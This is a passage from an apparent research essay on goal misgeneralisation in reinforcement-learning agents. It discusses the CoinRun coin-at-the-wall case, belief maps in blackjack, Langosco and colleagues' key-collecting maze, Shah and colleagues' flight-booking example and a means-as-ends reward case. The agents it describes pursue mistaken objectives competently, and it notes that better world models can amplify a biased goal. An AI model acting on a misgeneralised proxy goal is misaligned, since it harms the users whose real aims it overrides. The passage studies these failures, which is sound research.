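An agent has to learn readable predictions while it trains. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) had agents learn a "belief map", much like a successor representation, alongside their values. One agent, which had learned blackjack from a small, fixed set of hands, stopped drawing cards too early. Its map showed that it overestimated its chance of going bust. CoinRun needs this kind of diagnosis, although the blackjack case was easier because the true rewards were already known. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) builds an agent's action values from predictions that people can read, but it combines them non-linearly, so a tester has no single coin weight to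 set to zero.

A search found nobody who has run the test on CoinRun.

### Whether world knowledge generalises further than objectives

CoinRun seems to support the broader claim that an agent's knowledge of the world carries over to new conditions better than its objective does. After the coin moves, the agent still jumps and dodges well and errs only in where it goes.

But the researchers moved only the coin. Gravity, enemies and obstacles worked as they had in training, so the experiment didn't test most of the agent's world knowledge. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed it competently and lost points. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. The agent kept its abilities after the first change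 but not the second, so any comparison of how far abilities and goals generalise depends heavily on which changes the experimenters choose.

If the CoinRun agent expects a coin at the wall, its world knowledge failed, and the example counts against the claim. Other examples could also be failures of world knowledge. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent uses keys to open chests and earns reward only for the chests. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so another key was nearly always useful. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys. The agent may value keys for themselves or expect more chests.

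Langosco and colleagues' formal definition does not separate these readings either. It measures whether a path looks more like the work of an agent with some goal or of a mechanical rule. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. An agent that wrongly believed the goal was still there would have walked the same path.

Shah and colleagues give one example where only the objective can be at fault. A program learns to book flights by finding weights for cost, number of stops and night travel that explain a customer's past choices. The customer's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the weights 1, −5 and 2 explain the same choices. The program later uses the second set and books an expensive night flight, the worst one on offer. It knows the price and time of every flight, so it has nothing to predict and its mistake is entirely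 about what the customer wants. The example shows that an objective can fail while knowledge stays intact. However, Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are little evidence of how common it is.

An agent that wrongly expects a coin at the wall needs better predictions, but better predictions could make things worse if the agent wants to reach the wall. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes this risk for agents that plan with separate models of transitions and rewards. If the reward model is biased, a better transition model lets the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently.

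*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly an agent can do when it is rewarded for a step on the way to a goal. In the paper's example, an agent waits a long time in a starting state, passes through a middle state with a reward of −1, collects a large reward and returns to the start. If the wait averages 100 steps and the large reward is 20, the full cycle earns about 0.19 per step. But if the agent's learned reward for the middle state is +1 instead of −1, staying there seems to earn 1 per step, which looks better than completing the cycle. The agent then stays for good and actually receives −1 per step, the worst possible result. An agent that valued the middle state only because it expected the large reward to follow would have no reason to stay.
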